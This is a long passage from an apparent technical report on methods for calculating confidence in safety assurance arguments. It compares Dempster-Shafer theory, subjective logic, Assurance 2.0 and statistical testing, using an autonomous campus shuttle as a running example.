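W is the warrant, the rule of reasoning that connects the subclaims to the claim. With a belief of 0.95 in the warrant, the claim that the shuttle stops in time has a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.07 and an uncommitted mass of 0.18. The simple Bayesian calculation gives a probability of 81%, which lies between the belief of 0.75 and the plausibility of 0.93.

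Dempster's rule covers a different situation, in which two independent items of evidence bear on the same claim. If they have beliefs b₁ and b₂, disbeliefs d₁ and d₂, and uncommitted masses u₁ and u₂, the combined belief is

b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − b₁d₂ − d₁b₂)

For example, a fault tree with masses of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 and a set of tests with masses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 have a combined belief of about 0.81, higher than either alone. The denominator removes the mass in which the two items contradict each other, so that the totals add up to one. But such a contradiction is often what an assessor most needs to investigate.

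### Subjective logic

Subjective logic uses the same three quantities and calls them an "opinion". It adds a base rate, the probability that the expert would give the claim without any evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, explain how to derive an opinion from r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it:

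b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

In these formulas W is a constant, usually 2, that controls how fast the uncommitted mass shrinks as evidence accumulates. With W set to 2, the detection claim's figures of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 correspond to 17 pieces of evidence for the claim and one against, and the braking claim's three figures to 37 for and one against. The formulas are convenient, but they treat every piece of evidence as equal, even where a single failed trial would refute the claim.

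When a claim needs two independent subclaims, each with a base rate of one half, their joint opinion is

b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂)/3

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

and the rest is uncommitted. For the shuttle, this gives a belief of 0.83 that both subclaims are true. The expert then supplies two more opinions for the step of reasoning, one about the claim if the subclaims are true and the other about the claim if they are not. In their own example, Herd and colleagues use a belief of 0.95 in the first case, with the rest uncommitted, and complete disbelief in the second. With those values, the shuttle's claim ends up with a belief of 0.79, a disbelief of 0.07 and an uncommitted mass of 0.14.

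The belief is higher than the 0.75 from Cyra and Górski's rule because subjective logic uses the base rates to share out some of the uncommitted mass. A threshold for one method would therefore not suit the other. The complete disbelief, which Herd and colleagues choose to be conservative, is also questionable because a shuttle that detects people slightly late may still stop in time.

Their main contribution is a compositional semantics, a set of rules that gives each element and link in a GSN diagram a meaning in the calculation, so that confidence in the whole argument can be calculated from its parts. The analyst has to decide whether a claim needs all its subclaims or just one, or whether several sources support the same claim, because each case has its own formula. A goal stays conditional on its assumption, such as a dry road, until the analyst factors in the chance that the assumption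 is false. The analyst then marks the assumption as used, so that nobody discounts for it again higher up in the argument.

Herd and colleagues apply the rules to a small argument with three items of evidence and get a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncommitted mass of 0.21 for the top goal. Even when they assume perfect evidence, the belief only reaches 0.86, because each step of reasoning reduces it by 5%. A chain of ten such steps would reduce it to about 0.60. A developer could therefore raise the belief by leaving out steps, unless experts give lower figures to the larger inferences in a short argument. Herd and colleagues also warn that the formulas often assume independence where it does not exist, for instance when several performance measures come from the same dataset.

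### How many decisions the experts have to make

Diemert and Weber estimated the work involved by modelling an argument with 357 nodes, close to the average of 370 in six published cases. They compared a Bayesian method and a Dempster-Shafer method with their own method, Certus, which replaces probabilities with nine named levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain". The table adds subjective logic, which they did not study. Their typical case assumes that software supplies sensible defaults for four out of five steps.

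| Method | Input for each item of evidence | Input for each step with n subclaims | Decisions for 357 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | One probability | A combining rule, a leakage and n weights | 480 typical, 971 at worst |
| Dempster-Shafer | A verdict and a confidence level, each on a five-point scale | A combining rule, two figures for each subclaim and two for the whole step | 735 typical, 1,716 at worst |
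| Subjective logic | An opinion with a base rate, or counts of evidence | A combining rule and two conditional opinions | Not estimated |
| Certus | One of nine levels | Usually a standard rule; at worst, a result for each of 9ⁿ combinations | 390 typical, 10,141 at worst |

In this model, the work grows in proportion to the size of the argument. The Bayesian method needs about 2.7 decisions per node at worst, whether the argument has 40 nodes or 615. For the argument with 357 nodes, Diemert and Weber estimate that the typical case would take 14 hours with the Bayesian method, 26 with Dempster-Shafer and 13 with Certus. These are rough figures, since they assumed, rather than measured, five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step. Decisions about evidence take about 11 of the Bayesian method's 14 hours. Dempster-Shafer takes longer mainly because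 it needs two decisions about each item of evidence, though the second may take less than five minutes. Diemert and Weber also report 270 hours for the worst case of Certus, but their assumed times give about 94.

Diemert and Weber report that practitioners have named extra effort as a main barrier to using such methods, but even 26 hours seems modest for a safety case of that size. Some other techniques would take far longer. One described by Graydon and Holloway needs at least 51 extra GSN elements per item of evidence, which would add more than 6,700 to this argument. The harder problem is whether the experts' numbers are reliable. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim.

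### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence, drawn from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their technique with a single example that gave a plausible answer.

Researchers had gathered other evidence for only two of the techniques. One team compared its technique's results with the judgements of 31 master's students. The results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' own judgements varied when they repeated an assessment. That is encouraging, but the team had used the same students' answers to calibrate the technique. The other team presented its approach to 21 safety experts, and 13 of them agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. This shows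 that the approach appealed to those experts, but it is not a measurement of accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway then reproduced the published examples where they could and looked for variations that gave implausible results. They kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could blame a failure on unusual settings. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example in their papers that could be reproduced, and the third had an example that was not suited to variation.

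One counterexample concerns a Dempster-Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues. The top claim is that developers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all 21 of a system's hazards. A formal proof supports the claim for each of the first 20, with a belief of 0.80. The fault tree and tests from the earlier example support the claim for the last, with a combined belief of about 0.81. The technique averages these figures and gives the top claim a belief of 0.801.

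Now suppose engineers typed the wrong premises into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20, so the proof does not show that they eliminated the hazard. Belief for that hazard falls to 0.05 and disbelief rises to 0.90, but belief in the top claim falls only to 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues judge an argument by comparing belief with uncommitted mass, which is about 0.10 here, so this argument still passes because of the twenty good results, even though one hazard may be uncontrolled.

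The result also depends on how the hazards are divided. Graydon and Holloway merged the first nineteen into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the belief then drops to 0.079 and the argument fails, but they seem to have divided by 21 when only three hazards remained. The correct average is 0.555, and with an uncommitted mass of about 0.07 the argument might still pass. Their criticism still holds, because merging hazards in the log is enough to lower the belief from 0.765 to 0.555.

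Another counterexample uses a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. Their example argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. Experts are originally 90% confident that both hazards are gone and 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the network gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, the result rose to 90.0%. When they lowered it to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. An assessor who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would therefore still be 86% confident in the system. In the shuttle's case, an assessor could learn that the hazard log had probably missed dangers like the child in front of the bumper and remain almost as confident that the shuttle was safe. The fault lies in a table that gives completeness very little influence, and Zhao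 and colleagues themselves called its values "very arbitrary".

Techniques that multiply can fail in the opposite direction. In an example with 20 hazards, Graydon and Holloway had complete or very high confidence that developers had controlled 17 of them, and high confidence about the other three. Cyra and Górski's method gave "very low confidence" that the system was safe. It gave the same result when there was almost no evidence that developers had controlled one hazard but complete certainty that they had controlled the other 19.

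Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on techniques for calculating confidence to decide whether to deploy a critical system without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. Their counterexamples do not show that the techniques are worse than unaided judgement, which is also fallible. But the burden of proof is on those who propose a technique, and they had not run the necessary studies, such as testing whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument or whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

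### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a method, published in December 2025 and again in March 2026, in which they calculate confidence only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. When a step has several subclaims, they choose a formula based on why it has more than one.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are unrelated, confidence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the possible range. For subclaims with confidence c₁ to cₙ, they are

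max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ)

For the ten subclaims, the range is 50% to 95%. The lower figure applies if at most one subclaim can be false at a time, so that ten separate doubts of 5% add up to 50%. The upper figure applies if the subclaims are always true or false together, perhaps because they all depend on the same sensor data. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that in large arguments, small doubts about individual pieces of evidence can add up to a significant total.

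Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the lower Fréchet bound for general use. They stopped because the resulting confidence in the top claim was always very low and largely ignored the structure of the argument. Their new method has several formulas, which they compare using three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relationship between the subclaims | Formula | Confidence in the claim |
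|---|---|---|
| All are needed, dependence unknown | Lower Fréchet bound | 55% |
| All are needed, doubts unrelated | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | c₁ × P(c₂ given c₁) × P(c₃ given c₁ and c₂) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, weighted by risk | 86.5% |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each independently supports the same claim | 1 − product of the doubts | 99.7% |

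The third row uses conditional probabilities of 89% and 95%, and the fourth uses weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Three similar confidence figures can therefore produce results anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, so an assessor should check the formula at least as carefully as the figures.

The study of frontier AI safety cases gives an example in which each subclaim builds on the last. The main claim is that a company takes a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do this, the company must detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise the safety case within five more days and take the system offline within one more. The experts' confidence in these three subclaims was 48%, 81% and 56%. The lower Fréchet bound is zero, while the product is about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exactly right here because each figure assumes that the previous stage succeeded.

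Some steps also depend on a side condition, such as the completeness of a hazard list. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by their confidence in that condition. This deals with the counterexample based on Zhao and colleagues' network. If an assessor is 90% confident about the two hazards and 85% confident that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 76.5%. If confidence in the list falls to 0.1%, confidence in safety falls to 0.09%. Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.009% because they misquote 0.1% as 0.01%.

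Bloomfield and Rushby claim that none of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples affects their method. For the 21 hazards, this is true only because of the checks that come before the calculation. With equal weights, their average is 0.765, the same result as Ayoub and colleagues' technique gives. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors would already have rejected a subclaim that deserved only 5% confidence. That is reasonable, but assessors must either accept or reject each subclaim at the earlier stage, and the method sets no minimum confidence for accepting one. If they accepted one subclaim at 60% and the other twenty at 95%, the average would be 93%.

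That 93% is also mathematically too high. If the top claim is that developers have controlled every hazard, confidence in it can be at most 60%, the figure for the weakest subclaim (the upper Fréchet bound). Averaging doesn't work here because developers have to control all the hazards. An average is correct when exactly one of several cases will apply. For example, the shuttle's next trip will be on either a dry road or a wet one, so an assessor can weight confidence in each case by its probability.

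Dividing a subclaim can also change the average. With equal weights, subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten parts and keeps each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because subclaims should reflect natural divisions and splitting a claim should change the confidence in each part. A better defence is to weight subclaims by risk. If the ten parts share the original subclaim's weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

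The method is thus an improvement, but much of its protection comes from careful assessors rather than the arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this. They present the numbers as a supplement to the logical assessment, and the frontier AI study reports their advice to use the confidence calculated for higher-level claims only to make comparisons. A company could reasonably use the method to see which of two new tests would help its argument more, but it would be harder to justify deploying a vehicle because the result was 95% instead of 94%.

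### True, false or uncertain

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) labels each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. An expert may only call a claim at the bottom of the argument true or false if the knowledge behind it is strong. Knowledge is strong when plenty of representative evidence points the same way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy, its methods are sound and the expert has looked for counter-evidence. If the knowledge is weaker, the expert can still treat the claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

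A claim that needs several subclaims is true if all of them are true, false if any is false, and uncertain otherwise. Hafver and colleagues add a rule for side conditions. If the side condition is true, the claim takes the value that its subclaims give it. If the condition is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain regardless of their values, because the reasoning that connects the subclaims to the claim may not hold.

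In one example, a machine-learning tool looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that the tool finds cracks as well as experts who inspect the structure up close. Tests provide strong evidence that it does as well as experts looking at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs, and nobody in the example knows whether they do. The top claim is therefore uncertain, and the developer knows which question to investigate next.

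This method handles both of the main NASA counterexamples sensibly. If the proof for hazard 20 shows nothing, the claim about that hazard is uncertain, and so is the claim about all 21 hazards. Distrust of the hazard list likewise makes the claim that the system is safe uncertain. Grouping the hazards differently does not change either result.

The drawback is that every remaining uncertainty has the same effect, so one about the colour of the seats counts as much as one about braking. Hafver and colleagues tolerate this because they think developers should keep refining an argument, and nobody should accept it, until its uncertainties are resolved. Developers of autonomous vehicles may never be able to meet that standard. Hafver and colleagues mention that their rule could be turned into probabilities to find which uncertainties matter most, but they warn that this would suggest more precision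 than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

Labels can also hide small doubts that add up. If experts label ten subclaims "true" when each deserves 95% confidence, a claim that depends on all ten is also labelled "true", although confidence in it could be as low as 50%. An assessor could use the labels to find open questions, then use the lower Fréchet bound to check how much doubt the "true" labels might hide. This check needs only a rough confidence figure for each subclaim and doesn't assume that the subclaims are independent.

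## Treating the argument as a proof that must survive challenge

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after an argument has passed a logical check. The check is part of a method they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want developers to write a safety argument almost like a proof, so that anyone who accepts the evidence and assumptions must also accept the top claim. Developers and assessors then look for reasons the argument might fail.

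### Deductive steps and side-claims

A step of reasoning is deductive if its claim must be true whenever its subclaims are true. It is inductive if the subclaims only make the claim likely. Most safety arguments contain inductive steps, but Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, thinks a finished argument should have none. An inductive step has the form

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c

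where c is the claim and p₁ to pₙ are its subclaims. If the subclaims do not guarantee c, some premise a must be missing, and adding it would give

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ imply c

Rushby reasons that a developer who knows which premise is missing from a step in the argument should add it. If nobody can imagine a premise that would complete the step, the step is wrong. A developer who thinks a premise is missing but cannot identify it also cannot say how much doubt it creates.

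That last point is too strong. A company with records of a hundred earlier test campaigns could estimate how often a system passed its tests and later failed, without knowing the causes. But those records are also evidence, and the company could add them to the argument.

Assurance 2.0 puts the missing premise in a "side-claim", which accompanies the subclaims and must be true for the step to work. In the shuttle's argument over hazards, the side-claim is that the log contains every credible hazard and that the argument covers combinations of hazards as well as each hazard separately. Critics object that nobody can know a list of hazards is complete, so the step must be inductive. Rushby replies that adding the side-claim "is not a trick", because it directs the doubt to the evidence for completeness, such as how carefully the team searched for hazards and how well its method has worked before.

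The main practical benefit of deductive steps is that reviewers can check the argument one step at a time, which matters because a real case is too large for anyone to hold in mind. The reviewer of a deductive step has to decide only whether the subclaims imply the claim. If the step is inductive, the reviewer has to decide whether the gap is harmless, and the answer may depend on something elsewhere in the case. Rushby also rejects the separate confidence arguments that Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed in 2011. Further claims that merely add confidence do not help a reviewer decide whether the subclaims imply the claim.

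The result is still weaker than a mathematical proof. The claims are in ordinary language and the premises are plausible rather than certain, so the conclusion is only plausible too. A critic of this style of reasoning called it "natural language deductivism" as an insult, and Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the name.

### What "indefeasible" means

The philosopher Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a clock and believes that it is two o'clock. The belief is true, but the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. An engineer could be lucky in the same way if a stuck gauge happened to show the shuttle's real stopping distance.

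Philosophers have proposed several conditions to exclude such lucky beliefs. Assurance 2.0 uses one of them, that the justification should be indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that developers must have considered objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Developers may leave some doubts in place if they have identified them and judged them too small to matter. Developers and assessors can also use the criterion to decide when they can stop.

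Nobody can check whether a justification is indefeasible, because people feel no less confident when they have overlooked a doubt. The shuttle's engineers could have been sure of their hazard log even though it left out the child in front of the bumper.

### The five building blocks

A GSN diagram can connect a claim to almost any set of subclaims. Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, called blocks, so that authors have fewer choices and reviewers know what to look for in each.

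| Block | What it does | Example for the shuttle | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "Acceptably low risk" becomes "risk below the agreed limit" | The agreed limit is the right meaning of "acceptably low" |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over an explicit list | One subclaim for each hazard | The list is complete |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Stopping distance on the campus rests on stopping distance on a test track | The campus road has at least as much grip as the track |
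| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Stopping distance comes from speed, delay and deceleration | The formula fits these brakes |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it shows | The brake report supports "the longest stop in 40 runs was 5.8 m" | The report covers the right software release |

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby also keep specialist reasoning out of the main argument. In an example by Michael Holloway, a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument rests on four claims: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a good reputation as a driver, and has nothing going on that might affect his driving. Bloomfield and Rushby would have experts on young drivers explain why such facts are enough in a separate document, which they call a theory.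 The father's argument would then only need to cite the theory and show that it applies to Tim. Reusing a theory saves work, but a mistake in a popular one would affect every case that relied on it.

### Measured claims and useful claims

Evidence normally enters an Assurance 2.0 argument in two steps. The first supports a measured claim, which describes what the evidence is. The second, usually a substitution, supports a useful claim about what the evidence means for the system.

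During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. Abraham Wald realised that planes hit badly in the engine had not come back, so he recommended armour where the holes were fewest. Choosing the fuselage because it had the most holes would have meant treating damage to the planes that returned as a measure of which hits brought planes down.

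The shuttle's detection trial had the same kind of gap. The shuttle detected every standing adult in the trial, but the useful claim is that it detects pedestrians. If the company has to write down both claims, it also has to explain why a result for standing adults applies to children and wheelchair users.

### Weighing the evidence

For the step to a useful claim, an assessor needs to know how much the evidence adds. The probability of the claim after seeing the evidence does not show this, because it may have been high already. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which assess the contribution of the evidence itself. One of these comes from wartime codebreaking by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. For a claim C and evidence E, it is

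Good(C, E) = log₁₀ [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The top of the fraction is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is its probability if the claim is false. A score of zero means the evidence makes no difference, and a negative score means it counts against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the shuttle detects pedestrians reliably. The shuttle passes an easy trial with standing adults in good light. A reliable shuttle would pass this trial with probability 0.95 and an unreliable one with probability 0.50, so the ratio is 1.9 and the score is 0.28. The shuttle then passes a harder trial with children, wheelchair users and low sun. A reliable shuttle would pass this trial with probability 0.95 and an unreliable one with probability 0.01, so the ratio is 95 and the score is 1.98.

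Assessors update their confidence by multiplying their prior odds on the claim by the ratio. Someone who started at 50% would reach about 66% after the easy trial alone, or 99% after the hard trial alone. A trusting assessor who started at 95% would reach 97% after only the easy trial, while a sceptic who started at 10% would reach 91% after only the hard one. The trusting assessor ends up more confident despite having much weaker evidence, so the score is a better measure of the evidence than the final confidence.

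Repeating the easy trial would add little, because a shuttle that passed it once will probably pass again whether or not it is reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking instead for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false.

Evidence that seems to support a claim can count against it. Good imagined two worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. One also has 100 black ravens, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking a black raven is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black.

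The hardest number to estimate is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, because a claim can be false in many ways. Suppose the claim is that the shuttle misses at most 1% of pedestrians, and it detects all 100 in a trial. If detections are independent, a shuttle that misses 10% would do this about three times in 100,000 trials, but one that misses 2% would do it 13% of the time. The score depends on which of these miss rates the assessor considers more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby do not insist on numbers and accept that assessors may consider the question informally. That seems sensible, since even a rough answer would show that the easy trial proves little.

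### Defeaters of defeaters

Assurance 2.0 also borrows the idea of defeaters, though Rushby does not find the usual division into three types very helpful. Anyone who doubts part of a case can attach a defeater to it, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". This makes the affected claim "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Developers can remove the defeater's effect by refuting it, sometimes with a second defeater aimed at the first. If the defeater proves correct, they have to change the argument or the system, unless the problem is small enough to accept.

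Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The main argument is that the light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK, and a side-claim is that nothing else needs checking. A defeater challenges the side-claim because any of the three parts might work now but soon fail. A second defeater answers this doubt for the bulb, which is a long-life LED. Nobody has answered it for the switch or wiring, so the first defeater remains open and the top claim is unsupported. The investigation has shown that "OK" should include working for some specified time, and the electrician can revise the claim accordingly.

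Bloomfield and colleagues also treat a claim as unsupported if one of its subclaims is false. This is more careful than calling the claim itself false, as Hafver and colleagues would. If the shuttle turned out to need more than 6 metres to stop, the argument for its safety would fail, but the shuttle might still be safe because it detects people 12 metres ahead.

Developers can keep refuted defeaters in the file as comments. An assessor with the same doubt can then see how the developers answered it, and the next team does not have to investigate it again.

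### Residual doubts and the sentencing statement

Some defeaters remain because refuting them is impossible or would cost too much. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults and have good reason to expect no more, but a third is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby judge each residual doubt by its risk, which combines how likely the problem is with how bad its consequences could be.

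A doubt is significant if its risk alone exceeds the acceptable threshold, and developers must then remove or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Suppose people review the warnings that a software-checking tool cannot resolve. If each reviewed warning has a 0.1% chance of hiding a serious error, ten leave a risk of at most 1%, but a hundred could leave nearly 10%. Minor doubts are "manageable" if developers keep their number and total risk low enough. Doubts are negligible if even a large number of them would not matter, as with warnings about programming style. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain in the finished case.

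The logical check ignores any doubt that developers have accepted as residual, so the top claim can pass even if they wrongly called a doubt negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby currently rely on expert review to set the threshold and assess the risks, so an assessor should examine the list of accepted doubts as closely as the main argument.

Assessors finish by writing a "sentencing statement". It begins with their verdict, which is that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. They then give their reasons under headings such as these:

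- They understand the context of the decision and what is at stake.
- They understand the system.
- They can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the top claim.
- The evidence is, or is not, sufficient.
- They have actively explored doubts.
- They have identified evidence that could disprove the case.
- They have considered biases and fallacies.

The heading about evidence that could disprove the case is especially useful because it commits assessors to a claim others can check. If an assessor wrote that failing to detect a single child dummy would change the verdict, the company could run that trial.

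### Should the main argument be positive or negative?

Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation both use defeaters but give them different roles. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive main argument that the system is safe, with defeaters as challenges to it. They describe eliminative argumentation as an attempt to refute the claim that the system is unsafe. This description exaggerates the contrast a little, because the SEI's confidence maps also start from positive claims and then list doubts about them.

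The best reason to make a positive argument is that it explains why the system should work. An assessor can compare that explanation with the design, and later engineers can see what they must not change. A list of refuted dangers may not explain why the system should work. A positive argument is also easier to present to a regulator. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Natarajan Shankar's description of an assurance argument as "a brief, not a debate", though they add that some evaluators want to see the debate too.

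The reason for making a negative argument is that people tend to look for support for what they already believe. When BlackBerry QNX asked its engineers to argue that its product was unsafe, it found problems that its earlier assurance cases had missed. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that negative arguments can counter this bias, and suggest trying to refute a claim when it is hard to support directly. Their software lets developers do this by attaching an "exact defeater", which is the negation of the claim.

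However, their published rules do not quite work for such arguments. Suppose an electrician lists every reason why a light might be faulty and refutes them all. Under the rules, "the light is faulty" becomes unsupported, not false, so "the light is OK" is unsupported too. To conclude that the light is OK, the electrician also needs the premise that it can be faulty only for one of the listed reasons. A positive argument over hazards needs much the same premise, that the hazard log is complete, so neither form avoids the problem of overlooked hazards. The negative approach helps mainly because the team searches for problems, and a team can do that and still present a positive argument to the assessor.

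### Testing the method on a learned perception system

Bloomfield and Rushby created Assurance 2.0 partly in response to new kinds of system, but their 2024 paper on confidence mainly addresses conventional ones such as flight controls. They say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. They also say that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust a machine-learning system after the fact, because it lacks the structure that could provide those reasons. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* nevertheless adopts Assurance 2.0 for AI.

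The pedestrian detector missed 60 people in 12,000 verification images, or 0.5% of the pedestrians in them. The useful claim is that it misses at most 1% of the pedestrians it will meet in its operational design domain (ODD). If the images are a random sample of what the car will see, chance could easily shift the result by about 0.13 percentage points in either direction, so the detector is comfortably within the limit. To make the step from the measured rate to the useful claim deductive, the developer adds a side-claim that the images represent what the car will see, and nearly all of the doubt is now in that side-claim.

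Developers of conventional software can often support a side-claim with an established theory. For example, they can measure whether tests based on the requirements exercise every decision in a program, and use the result to argue that the program contains no unintended functions. A program has a finite number of decisions, so developers can count the ones the tests missed. They can't make a similar list of everything an autonomous vehicle's camera might see on a city street.

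Confirmation measures can still help the developer choose evidence for the side-claim. If the verification images come from the same streets as the training images, the detector will probably do well whether or not the images represent the rest of the city. If its probability of doing well is 0.95 when they do and 0.90 when they don't, the score is only 0.02. A trial on new streets in winter might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20, for a score of 0.68, though it would still cover only conditions that somebody thought to include.

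The remaining doubts are also hard to classify. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a car's vision system may misinterpret scenes for many reasons that are each rare but together cause it to fail quite often. Each reason might look like a minor doubt, but developers cannot keep the number of minor doubts manageable if they do not know how many there are.

Requiring deductive steps therefore moves the doubt without removing it. Rushby accepts this and says the aim is to isolate the doubt in the evidence. This is better than hiding it in the step from test results to safety, because an assessor can now ask what supports the side-claim. But Assurance 2.0 also lets developers label a side-claim as an assumption, which the logical check treats as true. Developers are supposed to justify the assumption, but a case with a poor justification would still pass the check. A case that assumed its images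 were representative could therefore look like a proof without answering the most important question, which is whether they are.

Developers can also make the safety case depend less on the learned model. Rushby describes systems in which a simple monitor checks for danger and can trigger a safe response. The monitor checks only one property, so engineers can be much more confident that it has no faults. If the main system fails on a proportion p of demands, and the probability that the monitor is faulty is q, the two together fail on at most p × q of demands. For example, if the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 5% chance that the monitor is faulty, they fail together at most once in 20,000. Rushby's text defines q as confidence that the monitor is free of faults, but the calculated failure rate would then rise as the monitor became more trustworthy.

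A short-range sensor could prevent the shuttle from pulling away while anything is within 1.5 metres of the bumper. The sensor would only have to detect that something was there, not recognise it as a child, so engineers could test its side-claims about range and coverage fairly directly. It would protect the child bending down in front of the shuttle. But the shuttle needs 5.6 metres to stop from 15 km/h, so at that speed its safety would still depend on detecting people further ahead.

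## What testing and operating experience can show

Suppose the engineers fit the campus shuttle with the short-range sensor and claim that the sensor's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³, where a failure means missing an object in front of the bumper. They can test the claim by repeatedly putting objects there and counting the misses. If the sensor misses none, their confidence in the claim depends on how many tests they ran and what they believed beforehand.

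### Tests without a failure

If the engineers know nothing about the sensor, they might treat every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A sensor with a pfd of q passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so after n successes they should believe in each value of q in proportion to that probability. The total over all values is 1/(n + 1), and dividing by it makes their beliefs add up to one. Their confidence that the pfd is below p is then

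(n + 1) ∫₀ᵖ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹

Before any tests, a uniform prior on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) gives only 0.1% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³. Confidence reaches 95% after 2,994 tests without a failure and 99% after 4,602. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the figure of 4,602. A claim of 10⁻⁴ needs about ten times as many tests. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence that the pfd is below p takes 3/p tests without a failure.

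Classical statistics requires almost the same number of tests, 2,995, without using a prior. A sensor with a pfd of 10⁻³ or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all, which is what 95% confidence means in this approach. Bayesian confidence is instead how strongly the engineers should believe that the pfd is below 10⁻³.

Testing on this scale is practical for some safety systems. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the computer-based shutdown system originally needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ on other evidence, and later tests under realistic conditions supported it with high confidence.

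Testing alone is not a practical way to support the most demanding safety claims. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of commercial aircraft, where a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Engineers would therefore have to test it for about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

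### Miles without a fatal crash

The same formula works for cars if each mile counts as a test. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use a figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2013. They cite a RAND Corporation study, which found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. Showing that cars are slightly safer than human drivers takes many more miles, because such cars will still kill people. RAND estimated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% lower, and Zhao and colleagues would expect about 43 deaths over that distance.

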